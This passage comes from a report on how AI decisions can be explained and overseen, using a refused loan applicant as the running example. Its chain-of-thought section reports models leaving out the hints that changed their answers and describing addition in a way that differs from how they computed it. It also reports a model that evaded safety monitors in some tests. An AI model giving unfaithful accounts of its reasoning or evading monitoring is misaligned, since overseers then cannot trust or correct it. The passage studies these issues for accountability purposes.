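The researchers knew several ways to correct the asthma pattern in the networks, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed correcting. For example, pregnant women might also have received prompt treatment, which would lead the networks to recommend sending them home. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could see the pattern and reverse it by changing one weight.

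Caruana and colleagues later trained a readable model on the records of 9,847 of the project's patients and tested it on another 4,352. The model reproduced the asthma pattern. It also rated patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain as lower risk, and the researchers suspected the same cause. The model was at least as accurate as the less readable methods they tried.

In a 2022 talk, Caruana said that the original model suited health insurers but needed repair before doctors could use it to choose treatments. Insurers want to know who will die under the usual care, while a doctor deciding whether to provide that care needs to know what would happen without it.

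### Signals that people cannot see

Shortcuts are easier to find when people can name the feature involved. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, a feature radiologists could not see in the medical images. The networks reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, including X-rays from hospitals that had supplied no training data, although radiologists generally believed the task was almost impossible.

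The researchers then tested possible explanations one at a time. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses reached at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached about 0.65. Removing the brightest parts of the X-ray, where bone shows, made little difference. In most cases the networks did almost as well with a ninth of the image as with the whole, and they could still predict race after filtering had removed all the anatomy a person could recognise. The researchers could not identify any feature of the images that explained the result.

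Other studies have been less successful at predicting race. Gichoya and colleagues acknowledge earlier work on 1,296 patients' chest X-rays that reached an AUC of only 0.66. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* used ultrasound videos of the heart, and its race predictions were less accurate and did not carry over well between hospitals. They seemed to depend on other characteristics that differ on average between racial groups. Gichoya and colleagues' X-ray result may therefore not apply to every kind of image.

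Gichoya and colleagues trained their networks to predict race itself, so their study does not show that a network trained to find disease uses race. But if a diagnostic system did use race, a radiologist could not tell by checking its decisions against the images. Gichoya and colleagues consider this a serious risk because other research had found that diagnostic models missed disease more often in Black and female patients than in white and male ones.

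Removing race from the carpenter's application form would likewise not guarantee that the bank's system ignored it, because a combination of harmless-looking details could stand in for race. The officer who reviews a refusal might find nothing wrong with any of those details.

### An odd move that was good

In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program built by the London company DeepMind, played five games of go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. On the 37th move of the second game, it placed a stone where experts would not normally play at that stage. Professional commentators thought the move was a mistake. DeepMind later reported that AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing there at about one in 10,000. AlphaGo won the game, and professionals came to admire the move.

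AlphaGo first learned to imitate human players and then improved by playing against itself, which let it discover moves that human teachers discouraged. It also chose moves to maximize its probability of winning, even by half a point, whereas people often judge a position by how many points they are ahead. Some of its moves therefore looked timid to people who were counting points.

Three days later, in the fourth game, Lee played a surprising move of his own and AlphaGo replied badly. Several of its next moves also baffled the commentators, who this time were right to call them mistakes, and AlphaGo lost. No one could have told which of its odd moves were good just from how strange they looked.

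That judgement is easier in Go than in lending or medicine, because both players agree on what counts as winning and every game produces a result. A player can win despite a mistake, so one victory does not prove that a particular move was good, but analysts can return to the position and play it out many times with other moves. Lending decisions cannot be tested this way, because nobody can observe the carpenter's same year both with the loan and without it.

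### What a jailed defendant would have done

Bail decisions show how hard it can be to establish whether a judge or an algorithm was right. After an arrest in the United States, a judge often decides whether the defendant goes home or waits in jail for trial. New York law required judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would not return to court. An algorithm can estimate that risk from past cases, but courts know only whether released defendants returned, not whether jailed defendants would have.

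In what researchers call the selective labels problem, the records contain the label, the outcome that an algorithm tries to predict, only for people whom an earlier decision-maker selected. If a judge released a defendant whom the algorithm would have jailed, researchers can check the algorithm's decision against what the defendant did, but they cannot do this if the judge jailed someone whom the algorithm would have released. Released defendants with the same record may have been safer than the jailed one, because the judge may have had a good reason that the file omits, such as his behaviour in the courtroom.

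In 2018 the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and four colleagues published a study that worked around part of this problem. Using several hundred thousand bail decisions from New York City between 2008 and 2013, they trained an algorithm on defendants' criminal records, current charges and ages, but not their race. To compare the algorithm with the judges, they relied on the fact that chance largely determines which judge hears a case and some judges release more people than others.

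Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 of another 100. The researchers start with the lenient judge's 90 and let the algorithm pick the ten riskiest to jail. That leaves 80, as many as the strict judge released. Because the two groups of 100 are similar, the researchers can then compare how many people in each group of 80 failed to return to court. The court recorded what all of these people did, so the researchers don't have to guess how a jailed defendant would have behaved.

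The algorithm's choices led to fewer failures to appear in court than the stricter judges' choices did. Judges also released nearly half of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest one per cent, and 56 per cent of those released did not return to court.

The study's most quoted figures come from a broader simulation, which suggested that the algorithm could cut failures to appear by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9 per cent fewer people without increasing failures to appear. These figures are less reliable than the comparison between judges because they rely on estimates of how jailed defendants would have behaved, based on released defendants with similar records. If judges noticed real warning signs that the records lacked, the estimates are too favourable to the algorithm.

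A judge may also have had aims other than preventing the outcome the algorithm predicted. She might release a single parent despite some risk that he would miss a hearing, or jail a man because she feared he would hurt someone, regardless of what the law told her to consider. The researchers therefore checked their results against other aims, and in their simulations the algorithm could also reduce violent crime and racial disparities in jailing. But statistics cannot determine how to weigh a missed hearing against a parent's lost job, and a judge who weighs them differently from the algorithm has not predicted wrongly.

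### Judging a single disagreement

Suppose an AI system refuses a carpenter a loan that an experienced loan officer would have approved. A regulator who knows only this cannot tell whether the system and the officer used different information, weighed it differently or pursued different goals, or whether one of them made a mistake. The disagreement is a reason to investigate, but it does not show which decision was right.

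The system's overall accuracy can overstate how often it is right when it disagrees with the officer. Suppose the system is right on 90 files in 100 and the officer on 80, and they make their mistakes independently. They would disagree on 26 files, and the system would be wrong on eight of those, almost a third, even though it is clearly more accurate overall. The cases people dispute are the ones on which the two disagree, so a bank that defended every refusal by citing the system's accuracy would be wrong far more often than the one-in-ten error rate suggests.

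The system could also be less accurate for people like her. To find out, the bank could borrow the design of the bail study. If applications had once been assigned to officers at random, some self-employed applicants with good records would have gone to lenient officers and obtained loans that stricter officers would have refused. The bank could run the system on those old files and check whether the people it would have refused repaid their loans. The system could not have been trained on those files, and there would have to be enough of them to rule out luck.

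If those borrowers mostly repaid, the system was generally wrong to refuse such applicants. If they defaulted much more often than the officers expected, the system had probably detected a risk that the officers had missed. Neither result would prove whether the carpenter herself would have repaid, and a high default rate would not make the refusal acceptable if the system had detected the risk through a stand-in for her race. To rule that out, the bank would need to know what in her file led to the refusal, and the reasons a language model gives for its decision may not be true.

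## What can be found out about why a system decided

To find out what in the carpenter's file led to the refusal, the bank's engineers can ask the system for its reasons, run it again on altered files, replace it with a model that people can read, or examine the computation inside it. If the system is a language model, they can also read the text it wrote while working through the case. These methods answer different questions, so a forum that asks why the system refused her needs to know which question the bank's answer addresses.

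### Dividing a score between income and debts

Feature attribution divides a prediction among the features, the separate pieces of information that went into it. It is a post-hoc explanation, meaning that a separate method produces it after the decision. The best-known version uses a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing a group's winnings among its members. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods, give a formula equivalent to this one:

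share of feature i = sum over every S of [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

Here d is the number of features, S is any group of features that leaves out i (including the empty group), |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the prediction when the system has only the features in S. The second bracket is what feature i adds to a prediction already based on S. The first bracket is a weight equal to the chance that exactly the features in S come before i when all the features arrive in random order. A feature's share is the average amount it adds over all possible orders.

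Suppose the bank's system predicts default from the carpenter's income and her debts. The predicted chance of default is 0.30 with neither feature, 0.50 with income alone, 0.40 with debts alone, and 0.70 with both. Income alone raises the prediction because the system links self-employed earnings to a higher risk of default. The two features can be added in two orders, each with a weight of one half.

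| Order of arrival | Income adds | Debts add |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Debts first | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.15 |

The shares add up to 0.40, the difference between 0.30 and 0.70. Shapley proved that only this rule meets four conditions at once: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable features get equal shares, a feature that never changes the prediction gets nothing, and when two predictions are added together, each feature's share is the sum of its two separate shares. Exact calculation soon becomes impractical, because 20 features form more than a million groups. Programs therefore usually estimate the shares from a sample.

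The carpenter can't tell from the two shares that the combination of income and debts also mattered. Income alone adds 0.20 and debts alone add 0.10. The remaining 0.10 appears only when the system has both, perhaps because it treats irregular earnings as riskier for someone who owes money. The formula splits that amount equally between the two shares.

Most models also cannot run with a blank for income, so the engineers must decide how to simulate a missing feature. They could fill in a typical applicant's income or average over real applicants who share the carpenter's debts. Sarpong and Commey note that these choices agree only when the features are statistically independent, which income and debts rarely are. Filling in typical values can create implausible applicants, such as someone with a tiny income and an enormous mortgage. Averaging over similar applicants can give a share to a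 feature the model never uses, only because it tends to accompany one the model does use.

The explanation also depends on whom the engineers compare the carpenter with. If they choose a typical applicant who has her income, the prediction starts at 0.50, and her debts account for the whole rise of 0.20. Sarpong and Commey work through a similar case and conclude that both answers are valid because they answer different questions. But a bank that preferred not to discuss its treatment of self-employed people could choose the second comparison and truthfully report that her debts explained the whole rise.

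Different attribution methods often disagree even about which features matter most. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six methods on eight models and four real datasets and found frequent disagreement. Of the practitioners interviewed for the study, 84 per cent had met the problem in their daily work, and the study found no principled method among them for resolving it. Sarpong and Commey report that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that both put the features in the same order. They also cite a proof that no method can meet all of a small set of reasonable requirements, so better software will not remove every disagreement.

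Some methods can also be manipulated into giving almost any attribution while barely changing the prediction. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind an attribution. A regulator could go further and require the bank to choose its method and comparison before anyone complains.

The carpenter could not work out what to do even from a carefully reported attribution. If she used her savings to pay off her debts, the system might count her smaller savings against her.

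### The smallest change that would have altered the outcome

A counterfactual explanation identifies the smallest change to the file that would have produced a different decision. The lawyer Sandra Wachter, the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt and the computer scientist Chris Russell proposed it in 2017 as an explanation companies could give people without disclosing how their models worked. They wanted it to help people understand a decision, challenge it, or get a better one next time.

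The engineers start with the carpenter's real file and search for the smallest change that would make the system approve it. The result is a statement such as "we would have approved the loan if your debts had been £4,000 lower". Anyone who can run the system can check this by submitting the altered file. If the system approves it, the statement is true of that system, whereas an attribution can't be confirmed this way.

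A true counterfactual can still leave out part of the cause. Suppose the bank refuses anyone whose predicted probability of default is above 0.45. If the engineers replace the carpenter's income with a typical one, the prediction falls from 0.70 to 0.40 and the system approves the loan. If they instead replace her debts with typical ones, the prediction falls only to 0.50 and the system still refuses. The bank would tell her that her income was the obstacle, although her debts had also raised the prediction.

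With a cut-off of 0.55, either change would be enough, and the bank could choose which one to mention. With a cut-off of 0.35, she would need both. The model calculates her score the same way each time, but the explanation changes with the cut-off.

Which change counts as "smallest" also depends on a scale that the engineers choose, such as how many pounds of income count as much as one year in the trade. Some changes are useless as advice, since the carpenter cannot quickly gain two more years of experience. And the explanation does not show why a feature mattered. The bank's engineers correctly found that a different postcode would have won approval, but they did not know whether the postcode mattered as a proxy for race or house prices, or because of an accident of the training records.

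She may not need to know that in order to challenge the decision. If the bank recorded her income wrongly, or if its own rules forbid the use of postcodes, a counterfactual gives her a specific point to dispute.

### Using a model that people can read

The bank would not need to reconstruct its system's behaviour if it used an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow from input to output. Such a model might be a short list of rules or a table of points for each fact about the applicant. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones.

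She objects to post-hoc explanation partly on logical grounds. If a simple explanation matched the opaque model in every case, the bank could use the explanation as its model instead. If it does not always match, it is sometimes wrong, and the carpenter cannot tell whether it is wrong in her case. This argument is strong against methods that imitate an opaque model with a simpler one, but weaker against a counterfactual, which is a claim about one file that the bank can test directly.

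Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, argues that people can challenge a decision only if they can examine the reasoning behind it and identify a specific point of disagreement. Leonelli also argues that someone who disputes an attribution is disputing an approximation of the model instead of the model itself. That claim is too strong for exact Shapley values, which engineers calculate from the model's own outputs, but Leonelli is right that those outputs do not show how the model reached them.

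Critics of Rudin's position worry that readable models are less accurate. She replied that the loss of accuracy is often negligible for tables of meaningful facts, such as loan files. The pneumonia project gives her some support. Logistic regression did worse than the neural networks, but the readable model that Caruana's team built later was no less accurate than less readable methods. A poor result from one simple model therefore does not show that every readable model would do badly. Her case is harder to make for X-rays or letters, because a single pixel or word means little by itself.

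Leonelli accepts Rudin's criticism but thinks that language models have made her remedy impractical in many fields: "One cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree." That is true of reading and writing tasks, but it is a poor excuse for a bank that already has the carpenter's accounts in a table and still gives them to a language model. The bank could have chosen a readable model and can be asked why it did not.

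Leonelli proposes a compromise for cases that involve a lot of text, using benefits decisions as an example. Experts first draw up a Bayesian network, a diagram of the relevant facts and how each affects the probability of the others. A language model then reads the claimant's documents and proposes values for facts such as employment, income and residence. The network calculates the result and, if the values are inconsistent, prompts the language model to check the documents again. A claimant could then challenge a particular value or link in the diagram.

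This is a design, and Leonelli says the step from documents to values remains unsolved. A language model that misread a payslip in a plausible way could still produce a tidy but mistaken record. A readable rule may also be unacceptable. The pneumonia project's asthma rule was easy to read, but readers needed medical knowledge to see why hospitals should not act on it.

### Tracing the computation inside a language model

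A language model is too large to read in this way, but researchers can trace parts of its computation. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by their employer, the AI company Anthropic.

The individual units of a neural network often do several unrelated jobs, which makes them hard to interpret. The researchers therefore trained a replacement model that approximated Claude's internal activity with 30 million simpler components, many of which corresponded to a recognisable idea. For each prompt, they drew a diagram showing which components influenced which others, leaving out the minor ones. The diagram described the replacement model, so it was only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, they suppressed or swapped the corresponding activity in Claude itself and checked whether the output changed as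 the diagram predicted.

In one example, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The diagram showed activity for Dallas leading to activity for Texas, and then to the answer, Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas activity with activity for California, the model answered Sacramento. This was strong evidence that the intermediate step had helped produce the answer, and they could not have got it by reading the model's output alone.

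The researchers also had the model add 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the total at about 92, while another used the 6 and the 9 to compute that the last digit was 5. Together they produced 95. When the researchers asked how it had reached the answer, the model's reply described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. That method correctly justifies the answer, but it is not how the model produced it.

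The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition separately from learning to do it. It learned to reproduce the many human explanations in its training text, but developed its own method of adding during training, without any such description to follow. A bank's language model might similarly have learned to write refusal letters the way loan officers do, but to judge applicants in some other way.

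In a medical example, the prompt described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and pain below her ribs, and the model suggested asking whether she had disturbed vision. Components of the model associated with pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the prompt never used the word. When the researchers suppressed them, the model instead suggested asking about loss of appetite, which fitted a different diagnosis. The suspicion of pre-eclampsia had therefore influenced the answer, and a doctor would also accept it as a justification for the question.

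These were among the successes, since Lindsey and colleagues obtained satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, they saw only a small part of the computation, and their method could not explain why the model attended to one part of a prompt rather than another. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), understanding the result for a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human work. The carpenter's file would run to thousands of words. The bank would also need access to the model's internal workings, which the company that sold the model might refuse.

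### What reasoning models leave out

Many language models now write a chain of thought, a text in which they work through a problem before they answer. Reasoning models are trained to do this at length. A bank could keep the text from the carpenter's case, and it would look much like the account she asked the branch manager for. Its value as evidence depends on whether it is faithful, meaning that it reports what actually influenced the answer.

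In a widely cited test published in 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave multiple-choice questions to two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, first without help and then with a hint that pointed to one answer. The six kinds of hint included an expert's supposed opinion and an answer key in the data attached to the question. When a hint changed a model's answer, the researchers checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer, so the length of a chain of thought is not evidence that it discloses what influenced the answer.

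Young repeated the experiment with 12 models whose weights are public. Each answered 498 questions with no hint and again with each of six hints that pointed to a wrong answer. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across models, and larger models did not consistently have higher rates.

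Models acknowledged the hint in 79.4 per cent of cases when it was presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but in only 35.5 per cent when it was a statement that the model had chosen the same answer before. A bank should therefore not assume that a model which reports one influence will report others.

The rates also depend heavily on how researchers run the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39 per cent in Anthropic's test and 74.8 per cent in Young's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, measured 59 per cent for the same model and 7 per cent for a DeepSeek model without training in reasoning. When Young classified the answers in a second way, the overall rate rose from 69.7 to 82.6 per cent. No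 single figure is therefore an adequate measure of one model's faithfulness, let alone that of language models in general.

In a rough keyword search, Young also found the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers shown to the user. Young suggests that the models suppressed the information, but they may have left it out simply because the instructions asked them to select one answer and did not ask what had influenced it. Either way, a bank that saved only the final recommendation could lose the one passage that mentioned the carpenter's postcode.

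The problem also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in answers to ordinary test questions. A bank could run a similar test by asking its model whether the carpenter is a greater risk than her neighbour, and then whether the neighbour is a greater risk than the carpenter. If the model answered yes both times and argued fluently for each answer, at least one of those arguments could not be the real reason for its answer.

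The bank could also adapt the hint test by running her file twice with different postcodes. If the recommendation changes, does so again on repeated runs, and neither chain of thought mentions the postcode, the bank would know that the stated reasons were incomplete. A chain of thought that does mention the postcode may still leave out something else.

### Monitoring that may be getting harder

An incomplete chain of thought can still help someone monitoring a model for problems. Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that the text need not reflect the whole computation as long as it tends to reveal the behaviour that matters. Developers call this weaker property monitorability, and AI companies rely on it when they use software to read their models' chains of thought.

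Monitorability can also decline from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) stated that Astra was less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what appeared in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information there. In some tests, Astra escaped detection by OpenAI's monitors.

OpenAI said the finding came largely from tests in which staff had instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions in other tests. OpenAI had also seen no evidence that the model hid reasoning inside apparently unrelated text. It still concluded that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought. Its admission of a decline is more credible because it had an interest in presenting Astra as safe.

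Future AI systems could produce fewer reasoning steps that people can read. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that Astra's use of looped transformers alarmed them. These networks pass information through the same layers repeatedly, so they can do more computation without producing text. The experts' main fear was that other companies would take the technique further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

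### Reasons that change with the instructions

Another concern, besides faithfulness, is that a developer or customer can change the kinds of reasons a model gives. Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Follow the Norm* with three small models whose weights are public. They fine-tuned each model, training it further on a narrower set of examples, to make one version that followed ordinary norms of fairness and another that broke them. They then gave the models dilemmas about secrets and favouritism, such as whether to reveal that an unqualified person had been selected over a qualified one.

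With no special instructions, the original version of one model, LLaMA, cited rules or professional limits in 40 per cent of its reasons and moral principles in another 40 per cent. After the norm-breaking training, 85 per cent appealed to self-interest, such as protecting a reputation. Instructions alone could change the reasons just as much. When the researchers told the models to value honesty and fairness, even the norm-breaking version cited moral principles every time. With the opposite instructions, the original version appealed to self-interest 85 per cent of the time.

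These percentages rest on about 20 answers for each combination of training and instructions, and the dilemmas were all variations on two basic stories. The results also varied between models, and the norm-breaking training had much less effect on one of the others. Still, the study shows how easily a bank could influence the reasons its customers receive. A standing instruction to refer to prudent lending might make every refusal letter cite prudence, whatever had led to the refusal.

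Nguyen and colleagues accept that the reasons a model gives may not reflect its internal process. They argue that a forum judges the account it receives, not hidden processes, and so should treat the model's reasons as testimony it can question. This is a sensible way to detect a change in training or instructions, which a sudden shift in the reasons may reveal. But it does not tell the carpenter why the system refused her. The bank owes her an account, and it cannot meet that duty by passing on reasons that it can instruct the model to give.

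The methods therefore differ in what they can contribute to such an account:

| Method | Does it identify the cause? | Can it help someone contest the decision? | Does it justify the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Partly: it divides the score among features, relative to a chosen comparison | Yes, if the bank states the method and comparison | No |
| Counterfactual explanation | Partly: it proves that one change would have altered the outcome, but may omit other causes | Yes, especially if a recorded fact is wrong or its use is forbidden | No |
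| Interpretable model | Yes, for the path from input to output, but not for why the training data produced the rule | Yes: a person can dispute a particular rule | Only if the rule itself is acceptable |
| Tracing internal computation | Partly: interventions can confirm individual steps | Rarely at present, because it needs access to the model and hours of expert work | No, though it can show whether a good reason influenced the answer |
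| Chain of thought | Not by itself: it can suggest causes to test | Yes, as a source of claims to check | It can offer reasons, which someone must check against the file and the rules |

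## How decision-makers respond when a system disagrees with them

At many banks, a loan officer has to decide what to do about the carpenter, since none of these methods settles it. She sees that the system has refused a loan she would have approved, but she cannot tell why, and she has other files waiting. She may turn away a good borrower if she follows the system, or lend to someone who defaults if she overrides it. Human oversight means that a person can review, override or stop a system's decision. It helps the carpenter only if the officer overrides the system when it is wrong, and she seldom finds out which of its decisions were wrong.

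### Relying on a system too much, too little or selectively

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability warrants. The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated it in 1999 with students in a simple flight simulator. All the students had gauges that they knew to be reliable, and some also had a computer that prompted them when something needed attention. When the computer failed to prompt them, the students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students who had only the gauges and faced the same events. When the computer recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, students followed the recommendation about 65 per cent of the time.

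Professionals also defer to systems that are wrong. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system, and deliberately made 12 of the ratings wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right but only 46 per cent when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent.

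Training in AI may not prevent doctors from being misled by a system's wrong advice. In 2025 Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to assess a system's output critically. All of them could consult a language model's advice on six written cases. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors' diagnostic scores averaged 73 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for the others. The trial was small, and doctors who could examine a real patient might have caught some of the errors.

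Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, a reluctance to use an algorithm even when it is more accurate than the person using it. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named it in 2015. In the first of their five experiments, 361 people used application files to predict how well business students had done. A statistical model made the same predictions. Only some participants saw the model's predictions and errors before everyone chose whether to stake a bonus on the model's next predictions or on a person's. About two-thirds of those who had not seen the model perform chose it, but only about a quarter of those who had, even though its errors were smaller than the human ones.

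An officer who remembers one absurd refusal might therefore dismiss the next ten, including the sound ones. But people do not always avoid algorithms. *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) combined 163 studies and found that people preferred AI to a human only when they thought it more capable and did not think the task required attention to someone's individual circumstances. This suggests the officer would trust a system more readily to spot forged payslips than to judge a carpenter with an unusual business.

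The third pattern is selective adherence, in which people follow a system when it confirms what they already believe and discount it otherwise. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for it in the Netherlands in experiments published in 2023. Participants imagined deciding which teacher's contract a school should not renew, and received a prediction of how well a teacher would perform. The researchers varied whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert, and whether the teacher predicted to perform poorly had a Dutch or a Moroccan background.

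In the first study, with 605 people, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. In the second, with 904, they followed an unfavourable prediction more readily when it matched a negative stereotype about the teacher's group, whether an algorithm or an expert had made it. The third study, with 1,345 civil servants, found no such pattern. It took place soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had used a discriminatory algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more careful. That is plausible, but the study had no comparison group of officials who had not heard of the scandal. The experiments also don't contradict Skitka's result, because she tested whether people follow a machine that is wrong, not whether they prefer a machine's advice to the same advice from an expert.

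In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy who made hiring or loan decisions with recommendations from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair, and their own prejudices also affected which recommendations they accepted.

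A bank that counts only how often its officers override the system cannot tell these patterns apart. An officer who overrides one refusal in 20 might be correcting the system's mistakes, or approving applicants who remind her of herself.

### Why adding a person can lower accuracy

In the earlier example of a system that is right on 90 files in 100 and an officer who is right on 80, the two disagree on 26 files and the system is right on 18 of them. The bank would get 90 files right if the officer always deferred to the system, 85 if she chose between the two answers at random, and 98 if she always chose the correct one. So she improves on the system only if she settles more than 18 of the 26 disagreements correctly, which is hard to do without knowing the reasons for the system's decisions.

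In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured how well people did alone, AI did alone and both did together. People with AI generally did better than people alone, but on average the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were mainly in tasks that involved choosing between set options, such as diagnosing or approving. The combination was more promising in tasks that involved creating something.

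Across the 106 experiments, most of which used brief tasks, people and AI together tended to do better than either alone when people were the stronger party, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. In an experiment on identifying birds, people scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. In another, people identified 55 per cent of fake hotel reviews, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. One likely reason is that people who know a subject better than the system are also better at noticing when it is wrong. As systems improve, the people checking them may therefore add less, unless they have information that the system lacks. The loan officer may have such information if she has met the carpenter.

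Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between experiments that gave people explanations and those that did not. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) had found a reason in a study where participants judged product reviews and answered law-school entrance questions with help from a system about as accurate as they were. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the system's answer whether it was right or wrong.

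Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose the cause of patients' breathing failure. The clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time without AI. An accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 when it came with heat maps marking the parts of the X-ray it had used. A deliberately biased model, which for example tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone over 80, lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. Even when heat maps showed that the biased model had used irrelevant parts of the image, accuracy was 9.1 points lower than without AI.

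Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) tested when explanations reduce over-reliance by asking people to find the exit from a maze with a system's help. When the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer quick to check, people caught more of the system's errors. When checking with the explanation took as much effort as solving the maze, they accepted the answer. The officer could therefore use a counterfactual showing that a different recorded income would have changed the carpenter's result, because she can compare the recorded figure with the accounts. She can do little with a report that income contributed 0.25 to the score.

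### Who gets blamed

The officer also has to think about what happens to her if she is wrong. If she overrides the refusal and the carpenter defaults, the file will show that she ignored a warning, whereas nobody will ever know if she accepts the refusal and the carpenter would have repaid. She therefore has a reason to accept the refusal even if she trusts her own judgement more than the system's.

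Experiments with mock jurors suggest that the law is likely to put less pressure on doctors to ignore unusual advice from an AI system than some legal scholars feared. Those scholars had expected standard care to be a doctor's safest course whatever a system advised. Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to read about and judge a doctor who received treatment advice from an AI system and whose patient then came to harm. The system recommended either the standard treatment or an unusual one, and the doctor either followed or rejected its advice. When the system recommended standard treatment, jurors judged a doctor who followed the advice more favourably than one who rejected it. When it recommended an unusual treatment, doctors gained no comparable advantage by rejecting the advice and giving standard care.

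Radiologists who miss something are more exposed to liability. Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) gave 1,334 people the case of a radiologist sued for missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer. For the brain bleed, 50 per cent sided with the patient when an AI system had also missed it, and 73 per cent did when the system had flagged it and the radiologist had disagreed. For the cancer, the figures were 64 and 79 per cent. Telling people how often the system raised false alarms reduced the share who sided with the patient over a flagged brain bleed. A radiologist who knows only that people judge a miss more harshly after a flag has a reason to defer to every flag, including the false ones. In both studies, people judged short written cases alone, without hearing lawyers' arguments or deliberating as a jury.

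Stilgoe borrowed the term "moral crumple zone" from Madeleine Elish, who uses it to describe a more general pattern. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish compares the person nearest to an accident to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. That person takes the blame despite having had little control over what happened, which protects the technology and its makers. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude, lost control. Elish argues that attention to their errors obscured how automation had left them unprepared to take over.

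In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona while the safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Johann Laux, who studies human oversight at the Oxford Internet Institute, does not excuse her, but he asks why the company designed a job that was bound to bore people and whether it checked for phones. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the crash, named her inattention as the probable cause but also faulted how Uber assessed risks and supervised its drivers. The criminal case placed more of the blame on her than the Board's investigation did.

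Laux also points out that people can blame someone after a crash because the harm happened at one place and time. A rejected job applicant, he says, may not know whether to blame the recruiter, the developer, the chief executive or herself. The carpenter is in the same position, so the officer who refuses her has little reason to fear blame.

### How estimates of nursing care became a lawsuit

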